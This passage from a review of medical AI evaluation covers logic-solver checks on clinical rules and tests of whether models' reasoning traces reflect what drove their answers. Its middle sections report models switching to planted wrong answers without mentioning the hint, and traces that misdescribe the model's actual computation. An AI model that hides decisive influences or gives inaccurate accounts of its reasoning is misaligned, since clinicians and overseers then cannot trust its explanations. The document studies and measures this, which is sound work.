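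Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if the model read the image correctly, the translation is accurate and the rules are right. A radiologist still has to check the findings against the image.

### What filtering removes

Singh and colleagues also used the solver to delete unsupported diagnoses from the impression. They tested this filter on CheXpert and NIH-CXR14, two datasets with disease labels for each image. By their formula, every filtered impression that still contains a diagnosis should have a soundness of exactly 1, because only supported diagnoses remain, but they report 0.93 to 0.98. These figures fit the same alternative calculation as before, with the image labels in place of the solver's verdicts. They therefore measure how rarely the remaining diagnoses disagree with the labels. This is more informative than a score of 1, which would show only that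 the filter had run.

Precision, the share of the model's diagnoses that match the labels, rose for every model on both datasets, by between 0.2 and 17.8 percentage points. Recall, the share of labelled diseases that the model names, fell by between 1.0 and 9.2 points. Singh and colleagues call the cost modest, but that depends on how high recall was to begin with. They publish only the changes, but the other figures make it possible to work out the approximate rates for MedGemma-27B:

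| Dataset | Precision before and after | Recall before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 30% and 30% | 14% and 8% |
| NIH-CXR14 | 40% and 58% | 39% and 36% |

On NIH-CXR14, the filter deleted about 56% of the model's wrong diagnoses and only 9% of its correct ones. On CheXpert, it deleted about 43% of the wrong ones and 42% of the correct ones, so deleting diagnoses at random would have worked about as well. The researchers prepared a separate set of rules for each dataset, which may explain some of the difference.

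A hospital would do better to flag unsupported diagnoses than to delete them. A radiologist who sees "pneumonia, no supporting finding" can look at the image again, but has no reason to do so if the software has already removed the word.

### Guidelines as code

Clinical guidelines are easier to turn into logic than X-ray signs, because many of their recommendations already have the form "if the patient meets these conditions, do this". *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turned such recommendations into short programs called functions. Each one takes facts about a patient, such as age and kidney function, and returns the guideline's advice.

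They began with 37,970 documents and kept 841 from American sources, because advice differs between countries. Language models extracted 3,796 usable recommendations and turned each into a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in a recommendation. About a quarter of the trees failed an automatic review, and 2,793 functions built from the trees passed every check. The checks confirmed that each function ran and matched its tree, but a language model judged whether the tree matched the guideline, so a misread guideline could have passed.

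Shen and colleagues used the functions to write training questions and to mark the model's answers during training, but not to check its answers afterwards. For some questions, they chose patient facts and ran the function to get the correct advice. For others, they changed one fact, such as the patient's kidney function, and asked the model how the advice would change.

Training on these questions raised the average accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B on four benchmarks from 53.29% to 58.77%. Giving the untrained model relevant guideline passages raised the average only to 54.12%, and training it on the raw guideline text lowered the average to 48.45%. The benefit seems to come from practice in applying the rules rather than from reading them.

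Training on correct rules doesn't guarantee correct answers. Across 4,170 test questions, the trained model corrected 325 of the original model's wrong answers but got 93 wrong that the original had answered correctly. To be surer, a hospital would have to run the relevant function on the patient's results and compare its output with the model's advice.

### Conflicts between guidelines

Specialist societies usually write guidelines for single diseases, but many patients have several. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) searched for contradictions among 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs that also protect the heart and kidneys. Language models translated each recommendation into a condition and an action. The logic solver Z3 then tested whether one patient could meet the conditions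 of two recommendations with opposing actions.

Xie and Du found 37 pairs of recommendations that gave opposing or differing advice for exactly the same patients. For example, one recommendation was to continue the drug in patients with very poor kidney function or on dialysis, and another was to stop it. In 115 pairs, one recommendation covered a subgroup of the patients covered by the other. The remaining 2,442 pairs, about 94% of the total, conflicted only for patients who met the conditions of both recommendations. Xie and Du report this share as 90.6%, which doesn't match their counts.

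The total of 2,594 probably makes the guidelines look more contradictory than they are. In one pair, one guideline recommends the drug for patients with diabetes and chronic kidney disease, and the other advises against it for patients with symptoms of low blood pressure. Most doctors would treat the second as an exception to the first. A single such exception conflicts with every recommendation that could apply to the same patient, so it can produce dozens of pairs. A clinician still has to decide which advice takes priority in the overlaps the solver finds.

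Xie and Du also measured how well the language models translated the recommendations. An expert compared 565 translated rules with the original text and found 80.1% exactly right. More than half of the errors came from lost context. For example, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) could lose the condition that the patient has diabetes, so the rule would apply to everyone. Other errors included confusing similar drugs, reversing a numerical limit and turning "should be considered" into a firm recommendation. The researchers corrected these errors before counting the conflicts.

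A comparison is reliable only if both rules are right. If each has an 80.1% chance of being right and the errors are independent, both are right only 64% of the time (0.801 × 0.801). Singh and colleagues had better results translating simpler X-ray findings. Experts in formal verification found no errors in 100 of their translations, though a sample of that size is still compatible with an error rate of about 3%.

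Even without corrections, the automated system found 89.8% of the conflicts in a test set of 226 pairs (F1 score 0.861), while GPT-5 found 18.6% when it read the rules as text (F1 score 0.298). The comparison favours the automated system because Xie and Du built the test set from their own system's output and then had experts correct it, so any conflict the system had missed entirely was unlikely to be included. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

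### Matching patients to trials

A clinical trial has written entry criteria, such as an age range, a minimum blood count and a list of excluded treatments. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (Qu, Ranaldi et al., 2026) uses language models to translate both the criteria and the patient's description into logical statements. The system counts the patient as eligible if Z3, a logic solver, finds that all the statements can be true together.

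One version of the system first infers facts that the description implies but doesn't state. If a man walks independently and does his own shopping, for example, the model infers that he has little disability. The solver can then exclude him from a trial for severely disabled patients. Without this inference, his disability score would stay blank and he would appear eligible.

The table gives average results for three language models on 200 patient-trial pairs from 2023, half of them eligible.

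| Method | Accuracy | Eligible patients accepted | Ineligible patients rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 58.0% | 91.3% | 24.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 60.2% | 82.3% | 38.0% |
| Solver | 74.3% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Solver with inferred facts | 75.7% | 75.7% | 75.7% |

The improvement was smaller on two older sets of cases. On the 2021 set, the solver with inferred facts scored 69.1%, which was better than direct answers (64.5%) but slightly worse than the solver alone.

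In practice, few of the patients a trial team screens are eligible. Qu and colleagues apply the 2023 rates to 1,000 patients, 50 of them eligible. With direct answers, staff would review about 762 patients, including 46 of the eligible ones. With the solver and inferred facts, they would review about 268, including 38 of the eligible ones. That is nearly 500 fewer reviews, but 12 eligible patients would be missed instead of 4. Qu and colleagues describe this as slightly more missed cases, but a missed trial could matter a great deal to a patient with no other treatment left.

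The solver also did better on some kinds of criteria than on others. Qu and colleagues examined a sample of cases that only the solver or only step-by-step reasoning got right. Numerical limits came up 34 times where the solver was right and 19 times where step-by-step reasoning was right. Questions of timing came up nine times, all where step-by-step reasoning was right. Logic can handle dates, so the weak point is probably translating phrases such as "within six months of the last treatment" into logic.

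### Missing and uncertain facts

Medical records leave a lot out, and a system's verdict can depend on how it treats the gaps. Singh and colleagues treat any finding that the report doesn't mention as absent. They argue that radiologists do the same, since a radiologist would normally mention anything important. The assumption is riskier for a model's report, because the model may have overlooked the finding. Findings that the report describes too vaguely also count as absent, so the system treats an uncertain finding as if it had been ruled out.

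Qu and colleagues leave missing facts unconstrained, so the solver can assign whatever values make the patient eligible. If a trial requires a certain mutation, a patient who hasn't been tested for it passes. That may be acceptable for a shortlist that staff will review, but it would be dangerous in a drug safety check, where a missing allergy record would count in favour of giving the drug.

*Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes VerClin, a system that classifies each condition in a coded guideline as entailed, contradicted, both (if the evidence conflicts) or unknown. When a guideline has several conditions that must all hold, one unknown condition is enough to prevent a match. If another condition is contradicted or has conflicting evidence, that result takes precedence over the unknown. A reason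 against using a guideline overrides a match only if it is known, so a guideline that recommends penicillin can still match when nobody has asked about a penicillin allergy. A hospital would want the system to ask about the allergy at that point.

VerClin also prioritizes serious possibilities even when the evidence for them is weak. It ranks each guideline's importance from 0 (critical) to 3 (low) and the strength of the match from 0 (strong) to 2 (weak), then adds the two ranks and 1. Lower scores come first, so a critical guideline with a weak match (3) comes before a low-priority one with a strong match (4). In an invented example, a man has chest tightness and a sore calf, and recently took a 13-hour flight. His first blood test for heart damage is normal, but that result doesn't remove the evidence for a clot in the lung.

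VerClin scored 50.44% on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult health conversations. The same underlying model scored 45.71% when given five retrieved guideline passages instead. Fan, Cai and colleagues drew the coded guidelines from the benchmarks' own marking material and refined them using failures on the target benchmarks, so they warn that the scores don't show how the system would do on unfamiliar cases. A language model writes VerClin's final answer, and no program checks that the answer follows the matched guidelines.

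None of these systems calculates how likely a diagnosis is. Suppose one rule holds for 90% of patients, and a second rule that uses the first rule's conclusion also holds for 90%. If the exceptions are independent, both rules hold for only 81% of patients, but a solver that treats the rules as always true will report the final conclusion as proved.

### Maintaining the rules and choosing the task

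A solver applies an outdated rule as reliably as a current one. If a hospital had coded the old leprosy guideline, the solver would prove that the 12-year-old with four skin patches needs two drugs, and would do so until someone changed the code. Each rule therefore needs a date and a country, as the source documents do, plus a link to its source sentence and a named person responsible for it. The hospital also needs a set of test patients with known answers to rerun after every change.

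The solver can do some of this maintenance. In a collection the size of Shen and colleagues', it would have to compare a new rule with 2,793 others. Singh and colleagues report that Z3 answers their queries in milliseconds, so at a similar speed the comparison would take seconds. Clinicians would need much longer to decide what to do about any conflicts it finds.

Formal logic works best when the rule has clear limits, the facts are already coded and breaking the rule could do serious harm. Checking a drug dose against a kidney result meets all three conditions, and a program can read both numbers from the hospital's systems without a language model to translate them. Logic is a poor fit for an open differential diagnosis, where a doctor weighs many findings that each make a disease a little more or less likely.

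Logic is also suited to checking for required steps, because learned verifiers often overlook missing ones. For example, the woman with a suspected clot in her lung needs a kidney test before her contrast scan. If her record contains no recent result, the program should warn the doctor rather than block the scan, because a large clot can kill her before the result comes back.

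## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Suppose a model advises against a contrast scan and gives this morning's raised creatinine as the reason. The result is in the record, and a coded rule confirms that the advice follows from it. But the referring doctor had also written "scan probably unnecessary". The model would have given the same advice if the creatinine had been normal, so its trace is plausible but not faithful.

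Testing whether the stated reasons produced the answer requires changing the input or the trace and running the model again, because rereading the trace can't show this. *MamaReason* (2026), a study of clinical models, makes a similar distinction. Reading a saved trace shows which diagnosis the text has named by a given point, while cutting the trace off there and asking for an answer shows what the model would conclude from the text so far.

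### Three kinds of test

Turpin and colleagues started much of this work in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, they gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position (B, for example). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position for the new question, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their reasoning traces, the models justified the wrong answers without ever mentioning the pattern.

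Researchers have since used three main procedures on medical models:

- In causal ablation, the assessor asks a question, saves the answer and the stated reasons, removes one reason and asks again. The assessor then puts it back and removes the next. The score is the share of removals that change the answer.
- In hint insertion, the assessor adds a cue that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the assessor checks whether the trace mentions the cue.
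- In a paraphrase test, the assessor rewords the question but keeps every medical fact. If the answer changes, the wording affected it, which the trace is unlikely to mention.

The wording of a hint can matter as much as its content, so *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) uses 64 paraphrases of one of Turpin and colleagues' hints, along with a negated version ("I don't think the answer is...").

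Ablation can test whether the answer depends on a finding, by deleting it from the question, or on a sentence the model wrote, by deleting it from the trace. The results can differ because a model could depend heavily on a fever in the question and not at all on its own sentence about the fever.

### Removing findings from the question

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA exam questions. Each model gave up to five reasons for its answer and supported each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only 10–12% of these removals changed the answer.

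One of the researchers' examples shows why the figure may be too low. A six-month-old boy has repeated bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair, and white blood cells with large pockets full of microbes. These signs point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited immune disorder. The researchers blank out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still describes several hospital stays for bacterial infections, so the model loses almost no information.

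Even complete removal would leave the silver hair and the abnormal cells. If two findings are each enough for a diagnosis, removing either one does not change the answer, although the model may have used both. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one reason at a time gives only a lower bound. An assessor could also remove reasons in pairs, but a trace with five reasons would then need 15 reruns instead of five.

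Their results also appear contradictory. They define the damage rate as the share of removals that turn a right answer wrong, and the rescue rate as the share that turn a wrong answer right. GPT-5's damage rate was 5% and its rescue rate was 31%. They conclude that removing reasons improved answers more often than it harmed them, but GPT-5's accuracy fell from 92% to 90%.

Both results are possible because the rates have different denominators. GPT-5 started with 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones. On average, a removal made 5% of the right answers wrong (4.6 answers) and 31% of the wrong answers right (2.5 answers), a net loss of about two right answers. Afolabi and colleagues report damage minus rescue as −0.28, although their published rates give −0.26. A rescue rate of 33% would give −0.28 and the same two-point fall in accuracy.

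Their figures for Claude also conflict. In the text, accuracy falls by one point, but in an appendix table it falls by eight, from 86% to 78%. The table is probably right, because the damage and rescue rates of 11% and 14% imply a fall of about 7.5 points.

### Answers that change anyway

A high rescue rate can also occur when the removals have no effect. Suppose a model always answers 84 questions correctly and gets each of another 16 right half the time. On the first run, it scores 92. If someone reruns all 100 questions without removing anything, about four of the 92 right answers become wrong, and about four of the eight wrong ones become right. Damage is then about 4%, rescue is about 50%, and about 8% of the answers have changed.

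An ablation study therefore needs a control in which the model answers the unchanged question again, as many times as there are removals. Afolabi and colleagues report no such control. They do acknowledge that they lack a neutral placeholder control, which would show whether the blanks themselves affect the model's answers. Without the unchanged reruns, we cannot tell how much of the 10–12% change rate came from removing a finding.

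The same problem affects a larger result from Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi's *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026). They had six models answer 150 MedQA questions and cite the clinical concepts behind each answer, then removed each concept from the question in turn. By their count, removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. The average was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones, where 1 would mean that every removal changed the answer.

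Bolla and colleagues suggest that a model can reach correct answers through shortcuts and then explain them in plausible medical language. Another possible explanation is that a model is less likely to be sure of an answer when it is wrong, and unsure answers change more easily. This also fits their finding that models which gave the same answer more consistently had lower ablation scores.

The researchers ran every unchanged question ten times as a separate measure of consistency. Those runs could also have served as a rough control, but the researchers did not use them that way. This table compares how often the model departed from its usual answer in those runs with how often its answer changed after a removal or a paraphrase.

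| Model | Unchanged question | Concept removed | Question reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17% | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 8% | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 4% | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27% | 28% | 51% |

OpenBioLLM's answers changed about as often when the question stayed the same as when a concept was removed, so its ablation score is almost no evidence that it used the concepts. MedGemma's answers changed almost six times as often after a removal, which is much better evidence. Across the six models, answers changed about half as often on unchanged questions as after removals. These comparisons are approximate because Bolla and colleagues don't state whether the ablation runs allowed as much random variation as the runs with unchanged questions.

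For three of the six models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept did. Some of the rewording may also have removed information. In one example, the original question describes a newborn with a small jaw and a cleft palate, but the printed extract of the reworded version mentions only "distinct facial features", and the model changes its diagnosis. Bolla and colleagues treat the clinical content as identical, but a doctor given the vaguer description might change the diagnosis too. An assessor should check that the reworded question keeps every finding before counting a changed answer as a failure.

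Their ablation of the same case has another fault. The researchers report that the answer changed when they removed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder and one of the five concepts the model cited. But the case as printed never mentions DiGeorge syndrome, so there was apparently nothing to remove, and if the question stayed the same, the answer changed by chance.

Bolla and colleagues also warn against trusting a diagnosis because two models agree on it. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. But the concepts a single model cited overlapped by only 3–14% from one run to the next. The low overlap between models may therefore reflect inconsistency in how they name and select concepts, rather than different reasons for the diagnosis.

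### Removing sentences from the trace

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, by deleting one sentence of the trace at a time. On 486 medical questions, a deletion changed Claude's answer less than 2% of the time. On medical questions, the figure was 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 48% for the reasoning version of Grok-4.

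In the opening example, a man develops kidney damage and a net-like rash after a heart procedure. Step 3 of the trace mentions a raised count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, and step 11 names the diagnosis, cholesterol embolisation syndrome. If an assessor deletes step 3, the model can still copy the diagnosis from step 11. A fairer test would also delete every later step that depends on the eosinophils or states the conclusion.

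A model's accuracy can also depend on its trace without depending on any single step. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of a set of school maths problems when it had to answer directly and 96% when it wrote out its steps, but deleting a single step changed only 1% of its answers. Basu and Chakraborty call this scaffolding, and distinguish it from decoration, where no single step matters and the trace as a whole doesn't improve accuracy either.

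An experiment with invented film reviews suggests how to design a more informative test. Deleting a reasoning step changed Claude's answer 3% of the time when a review contained one clear cue, but 35% of the time when cues conflicted, as in "terrible acting but beautiful story". A medical test could likewise use cases in which a single finding decides between two diagnoses, because other findings can't make up for its loss.

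Asking a model for more explanation doesn't seem to make its answer depend more on its stated steps. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote longer traces, but the share of step deletions that changed its answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

Editing a trace can change a model's answer even if the model doesn't rely on reasoning it wrote itself. Barez and colleagues point out that an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write, so the answer can change because the text is strange. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of medical models that read images, raises the possibility that a model follows an altered trace because it follows whatever text it receives.

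### Editing both the question and the trace

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) combined several tests on 14 models and four sets of medical questions. They changed the patient's age or sex, reversed findings ("reports fever" became "does not report fever") and swapped words such as "mild" and "severe". They then checked whether the new trace mentioned the change and whether the answer changed.

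In one question, researchers replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain sickness". Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and gave the same drug as before. Across the 11 models whose reasoning traces they could examine, 72.9% of edits were not mentioned in the trace and did not change the answer.

The unchanged answers were mostly acceptable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and never agreed that an edit had clearly made another answer correct. The evidence against the models therefore comes from the traces, and the 72.9% is harder to interpret. A trace that discusses the acute form after the question has changed to the chronic one is wrong, but a trace doesn't need to mention a patient's new age if age doesn't affect the answer. Xu and colleagues recognise that a model can take a change into account without repeating it.

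Two of their other results don't depend on what the trace mentions. Among the nine models they compared, the median accuracy was 0.4 points higher without a trace than with one. When the researchers cut traces short or deleted, altered or reordered steps, accuracy changed by at most 1.7 points for 12 of the 14 models. However, each model still had the full question and could continue from the damaged trace, so it could work out the answer again.

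These results suggest that models mostly don't need their traces for exam questions like these, but they may need them for harder cases. Barez and colleagues describe research in which models needed their traces for complex tasks because they had to store intermediate results in the text. A hospital should therefore test the model on cases it often gets wrong without a trace.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

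Hint tests have a statistical advantage over ablation because random changes spread across all the other options, while a hint that works pushes answers towards one of them. In a second experiment, Afolabi and colleagues added to each question a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct.

| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Mentioned using the hint |
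|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

These effects are too large to be plausibly due to chance. Claude followed the hint about 80% of the time whether or not its reasoning mentioned the hint, so mentioning it didn't help the model resist it. The mention could still help readers, who would at least know to ask where the hint came from.

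The test conditions made the models look worse than they might in a clinic. The hint stated the answer outright, and a model could reasonably take it as information from whoever set the question. The models also had only two to four sentences to explain their answers. A program searched these explanations for set phrases such as "based on the hint", so it could have missed subtler acknowledgements. A more realistic test would put a tentative diagnosis in a referral letter.

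Turpin and colleagues' older test had almost no effect on the same models. After three examples in which the correct answer was option B, the models wrongly chose B in only 1–2% of cases. An assessor who used only that test would have passed all three models, even though they followed most of the explicit hints.

Ji and colleagues tried a wider range of hints in *MedOmni-45°*. They wrote seven kinds for each of 1,804 medical questions, including an appeal to a clinical guideline, a suggestion from the user, a highlighted option and a supposed earlier answer from the model. Each kind came in two versions that favoured different options. Seven models answered each question once with each hint and once without any, for a total of about 189,000 runs.

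Despite their broader definition of faithfulness, their formula measures only whether the trace acknowledges the hint:

Sycophancy = switches to the hinted answer / all hinted questions

Faithfulness = acknowledged switches / all hinted questions

As printed, the faithfulness score can't exceed the sycophancy score, so models that resist hints score lower. Suppose one model switches its answer on 10 of 100 questions and acknowledges the hint every time, while another switches on 60 and acknowledges the hint on 20 of them. The first scores 10% for faithfulness and the second 20%. Dividing the acknowledgements by the number of switches, rather than by all 100 questions, gives 100% and 33%, which is a more sensible ranking.

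Ji and colleagues combine faithfulness and resistance to hints into a safety score and plot it against accuracy. No model crossed the 45° line where safety and accuracy are equal, and QwQ-32B came closest at 43.81°. The angle measures balance rather than quality, since a model that scored 30% on both would lie on the line. The separate rates of switching and acknowledgement are more useful to a hospital.

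### The dispute over what a trace explains

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace alone can't explain a model's answer. They say a faithful trace must include every important cause of the answer and correctly describe how those causes led to it. They doubt that current models can do this reliably, because a model carries out many computations at once and the trace is a single sequence of text. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of approximate lookup, but when asked how, it described adding digit by digit and carrying.

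They also sampled 1,000 recent papers to see how researchers use traces. Of the 35 about medical AI, 14 relied on the trace as a true account of the model's reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a trace can be incomplete without being unfaithful. Any short explanation leaves things out, so omitting a hint doesn't prove that the trace misrepresents the rest of the reasoning. In their main experiments, they gave small models general-knowledge questions with hints, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion. When the models switched to the hinted answer, at least 80% of the traces didn't mention the hint. But replacing those traces with three dots often changed the answer (in up to 60% of cases for one model), which means that many of the traces had some influence on it.

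They then measured how much of the hint's influence passed through the trace. They used the probability of the hinted answer in three cases: the original question with the original trace, the hinted question with the original trace, and the original question with the trace the model wrote after seeing the hint.

Direct effect = P(hint, original trace) − P(no hint, original trace)

Indirect effect = P(no hint, new trace) − P(no hint, original trace)

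Suppose the three probabilities are 10%, 35% and 40%. The direct effect is 25 points (35 minus 10) and the indirect effect is 30 (40 minus 10), so the new trace makes the model more likely to give the hinted answer even when the hint is gone. Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects above zero for all three small models with the professor's hint, including in traces that never mentioned the professor.

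Another of their arguments is weaker. They had the models write many traces for each question and found that, for one model, the chance of at least one trace mentioning the professor rose to nearly 90% with 16 traces. They take this as a sign that single traces are often just incomplete. But if each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning him, the chance of a mention in 16 traces would already be 89% (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and a clinician, who usually reads one trace, would probably not see it. The model they used to detect mentions was also unreliable, although the results of their other tests held up when they kept only traces without any of the hint's words.

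The two sides disagree mainly about whether leaving out a decisive influence makes a trace unfaithful or only incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all traces are faithful, and Barez and colleagues still want people to use traces for communication and monitoring. Both sides recommend further tests.

The omission matters to a clinician whichever name is used. If a referral letter decided the diagnosis, the clinician needs to know, because the model's answer is then not an independent opinion. But if the letter influenced the answer indirectly, through the trace, it may have left a weak inference or an overstated finding there that a clinician or verifier could catch.

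### What a pass or a fail means

If removing a finding changes the answer clearly more often than rerunning the unchanged question does, the answer depended on that finding. But the model may still have used the finding incorrectly. For example, a model that always diagnosed pneumonia when it read "cough" would pass this test.

If removing the finding doesn't change the answer, the assessor has learned less, because the other findings may have been enough to support it. It can help to remove several findings together, or to use a case in which only one finding distinguishes two diagnoses. If removing that one finding still doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't rely on it, and a trace that cites it as the reason is misleading.

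A failed hint test is the clearest negative result. If a model repeatedly switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, its traces can't be trusted to reveal that kind of influence. A pass applies only to the hints tested, so a model that resists a blunt instruction may still follow a senior doctor's opinion. Passing a paraphrase test shows that the answer is stable, but a model that had memorised the question would pass too.

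A trace with any of these failures can still be useful. Xu and colleagues call a trace decorative if it doesn't drive the answer, and they note that such a trace can still help a reader check the answer. But an engineer who uses a decorative trace to find out why the model made a mistake may fix the wrong thing.

A hospital can't rely on published results for its own model. Jiang and colleagues found only one clinical ablation study in their October 2026 review. Their search missed some studies, but those by Afolabi, Bolla, Basu, Xu and their colleagues all used multiple-choice exam questions rather than patient records. The developers of GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have since released newer models. But the tests are cheap to repeat. Basu and Chakraborty put the cost of theirs at $1–2 per model for each set of questions.

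The hospital can also run the test on every patient for influences it can name in advance. The software would send each case to the model twice, once with the referring doctor's suggested diagnosis and once without, and alert the clinician if the answers differed. Some answers would differ by chance, so the hospital would first need to measure how often the model gives different answers to identical cases.

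## Scoring clinical reasoning with rubrics and benchmarks

Running a case twice can show whether a referral letter influenced the model, but judging the quality of its reasoning requires a standard to score it against. A rubric is a list of scoring criteria, and a benchmark is a fixed set of cases with a scoring method. Jiang and colleagues reviewed both and found no instrument that covers all of clinical reasoning, so an assessor usually has to combine several. An instrument's name can also be misleading. DR.BENCH, for example, is labelled "diagnostic reasoning", but its scores depend largely on how many words the model's text shares with a reference answer.

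### Tools made for human learners

Medical teachers were scoring clinical reasoning before large language models existed. IDEA, a 2015 tool for grading students' hospital admission notes, has four parts: an interpretive summary of the case, a differential diagnosis, an explanation of the reasoning, and alternative diagnoses.

Its designers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between notes rather than from the graders. Jiang and colleagues report values of 0.53 for reporting, 0.64 for diagnostic reasoning and 0.63 for decision-making. These are high enough for giving a student feedback but not for deciding who passes. Revised-IDEA, a 2022 version for the admission notes of qualified doctors in training, reached 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.90). Nobody has yet established that graders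 agree as well when they score text from a model.

Revised-IDEA also has a low ceiling. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 earned full marks on it for nearly every response. The rubric could still identify a weak model, but a hospital couldn't use it to choose between two strong ones.

The script concordance test measures how a new finding changes someone's opinion. Suppose a doctor suspects a clot in the lung and then learns that the patient has a swollen calf. The test-taker and a panel of experts each rate how this changes the likelihood of a clot, on a five-point scale from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (unchanged) to +2 (much more likely). In the usual scoring, the experts' most common answer earns a full point, and other answers earn partial credit in proportion to how many experts chose them. If six experts choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0, an answer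 of +2 earns half a point.

In 2025, McCoy and colleagues gave ten models 750 of these items and compared the models with students, residents and attending physicians. According to Jiang and colleagues, even the reasoning models scored much lower than they do on multiple-choice exams. They chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely, which suggests overconfidence. A doctor who followed such a model might stop looking for other causes after one suggestive result.

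The total score can mislead, though, because experts seldom agree on an extreme rating. Someone who always avoided −2 and +2 could gain points without reasoning any better. An assessor should therefore count errors of direction separately from errors of size, since a model that answers +2 when the experts say +1 is still right about which way the evidence points.

### Written answers against expert criteria

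OpenAI's HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations, scored against 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians helped write. Each criterion has a weight, which can be negative for harmful content. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) report that the best scores at HealthBench's release in 2025 were 60% overall and 32% on the 1,000 hardest conversations. They describe the 32% as still the top score, but VerClin, the system that matches patients to coded guidelines, has since passed 50% on those conversations.

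HealthBench scores communication and instruction-following as well as accuracy and completeness, so a model can earn many of its points without showing how it reasoned. MedR-Bench is closer to a test of reasoning, with 1,453 cases (957 on diagnosis and 496 on treatment) and reference reasoning drawn from published case reports. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that MedR-Bench's evaluator splits a response into steps and checks them against outside sources. It scores whether the steps are true, whether they contribute anything, and whether any are missing. The models' individual steps were mostly accurate, but the models left out critical ones.

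MedThink-Bench has 500 difficult questions in ten areas of medicine, each with step-by-step reasoning that experts agreed on. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) score a response by the share of the experts' points it covers. In one question, a 62-year-old man in hospital after a stroke develops a fever, a cough and a new shadow on his chest X-ray. The experts' three points are that he has a bacterial infection, that he probably caught pneumonia in hospital, and that the usual cause in such a patient is *Staphylococcus aureus*. Llama-3.3-70B makes the first two points but names a different bacterium, so it scores 2/3 for reasoning despite its wrong answer.

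The same response describes a white cell count of 8,900 as slightly elevated, although that is normal. False statements like this don't lower the score, which counts only the points a response covers. The reference is also questionable, since the experts list the same normal count as a sign of infection.

When human experts scored twelve models this way, the averages ranged from 0.453 for Med42-70B to 0.759 for MedGemma-27B. MedGemma-27B is a fairly small medical model, but it scored higher than OpenAI's o3. Zhou and colleagues conclude that smaller models can reason better than larger ones. The higher scores may instead reflect fuller written explanations, because unwritten steps earn no credit. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier.

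### Reasoning over patient records

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applies the script concordance method to real patients. It divides 194 emergency cases into steps. At each step, the model receives a new piece of evidence, rates how it changes the likelihood of each candidate diagnosis, and ranks the diagnoses again. Two emergency physicians rated the same steps, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time, so we shouldn't expect a model to match the final ratings perfectly.

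The researchers compared the models' ratings with the physicians' using a weighted kappa, which penalizes confusing +2 with −2 four times as much as confusing +2 with +1. Seven of the eight models scored between 0.65 and 0.69. By the last step, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning ranked the correct diagnosis first in 70.1% of cases. This rose to 88.1% when the model also received the physicians' reasons for their ratings.

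Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models know enough medicine but struggle to revise their beliefs as evidence arrives. Two details weaken that explanation. The physicians' reasons can give the answer away, as when one physician states that a clot in the lung is the least likely diagnosis. Seven of the eight models also did better step by step than when they received all the evidence at once (GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning got 61.9% all at once). If revising beliefs were the main problem, they should have done worse step by step.

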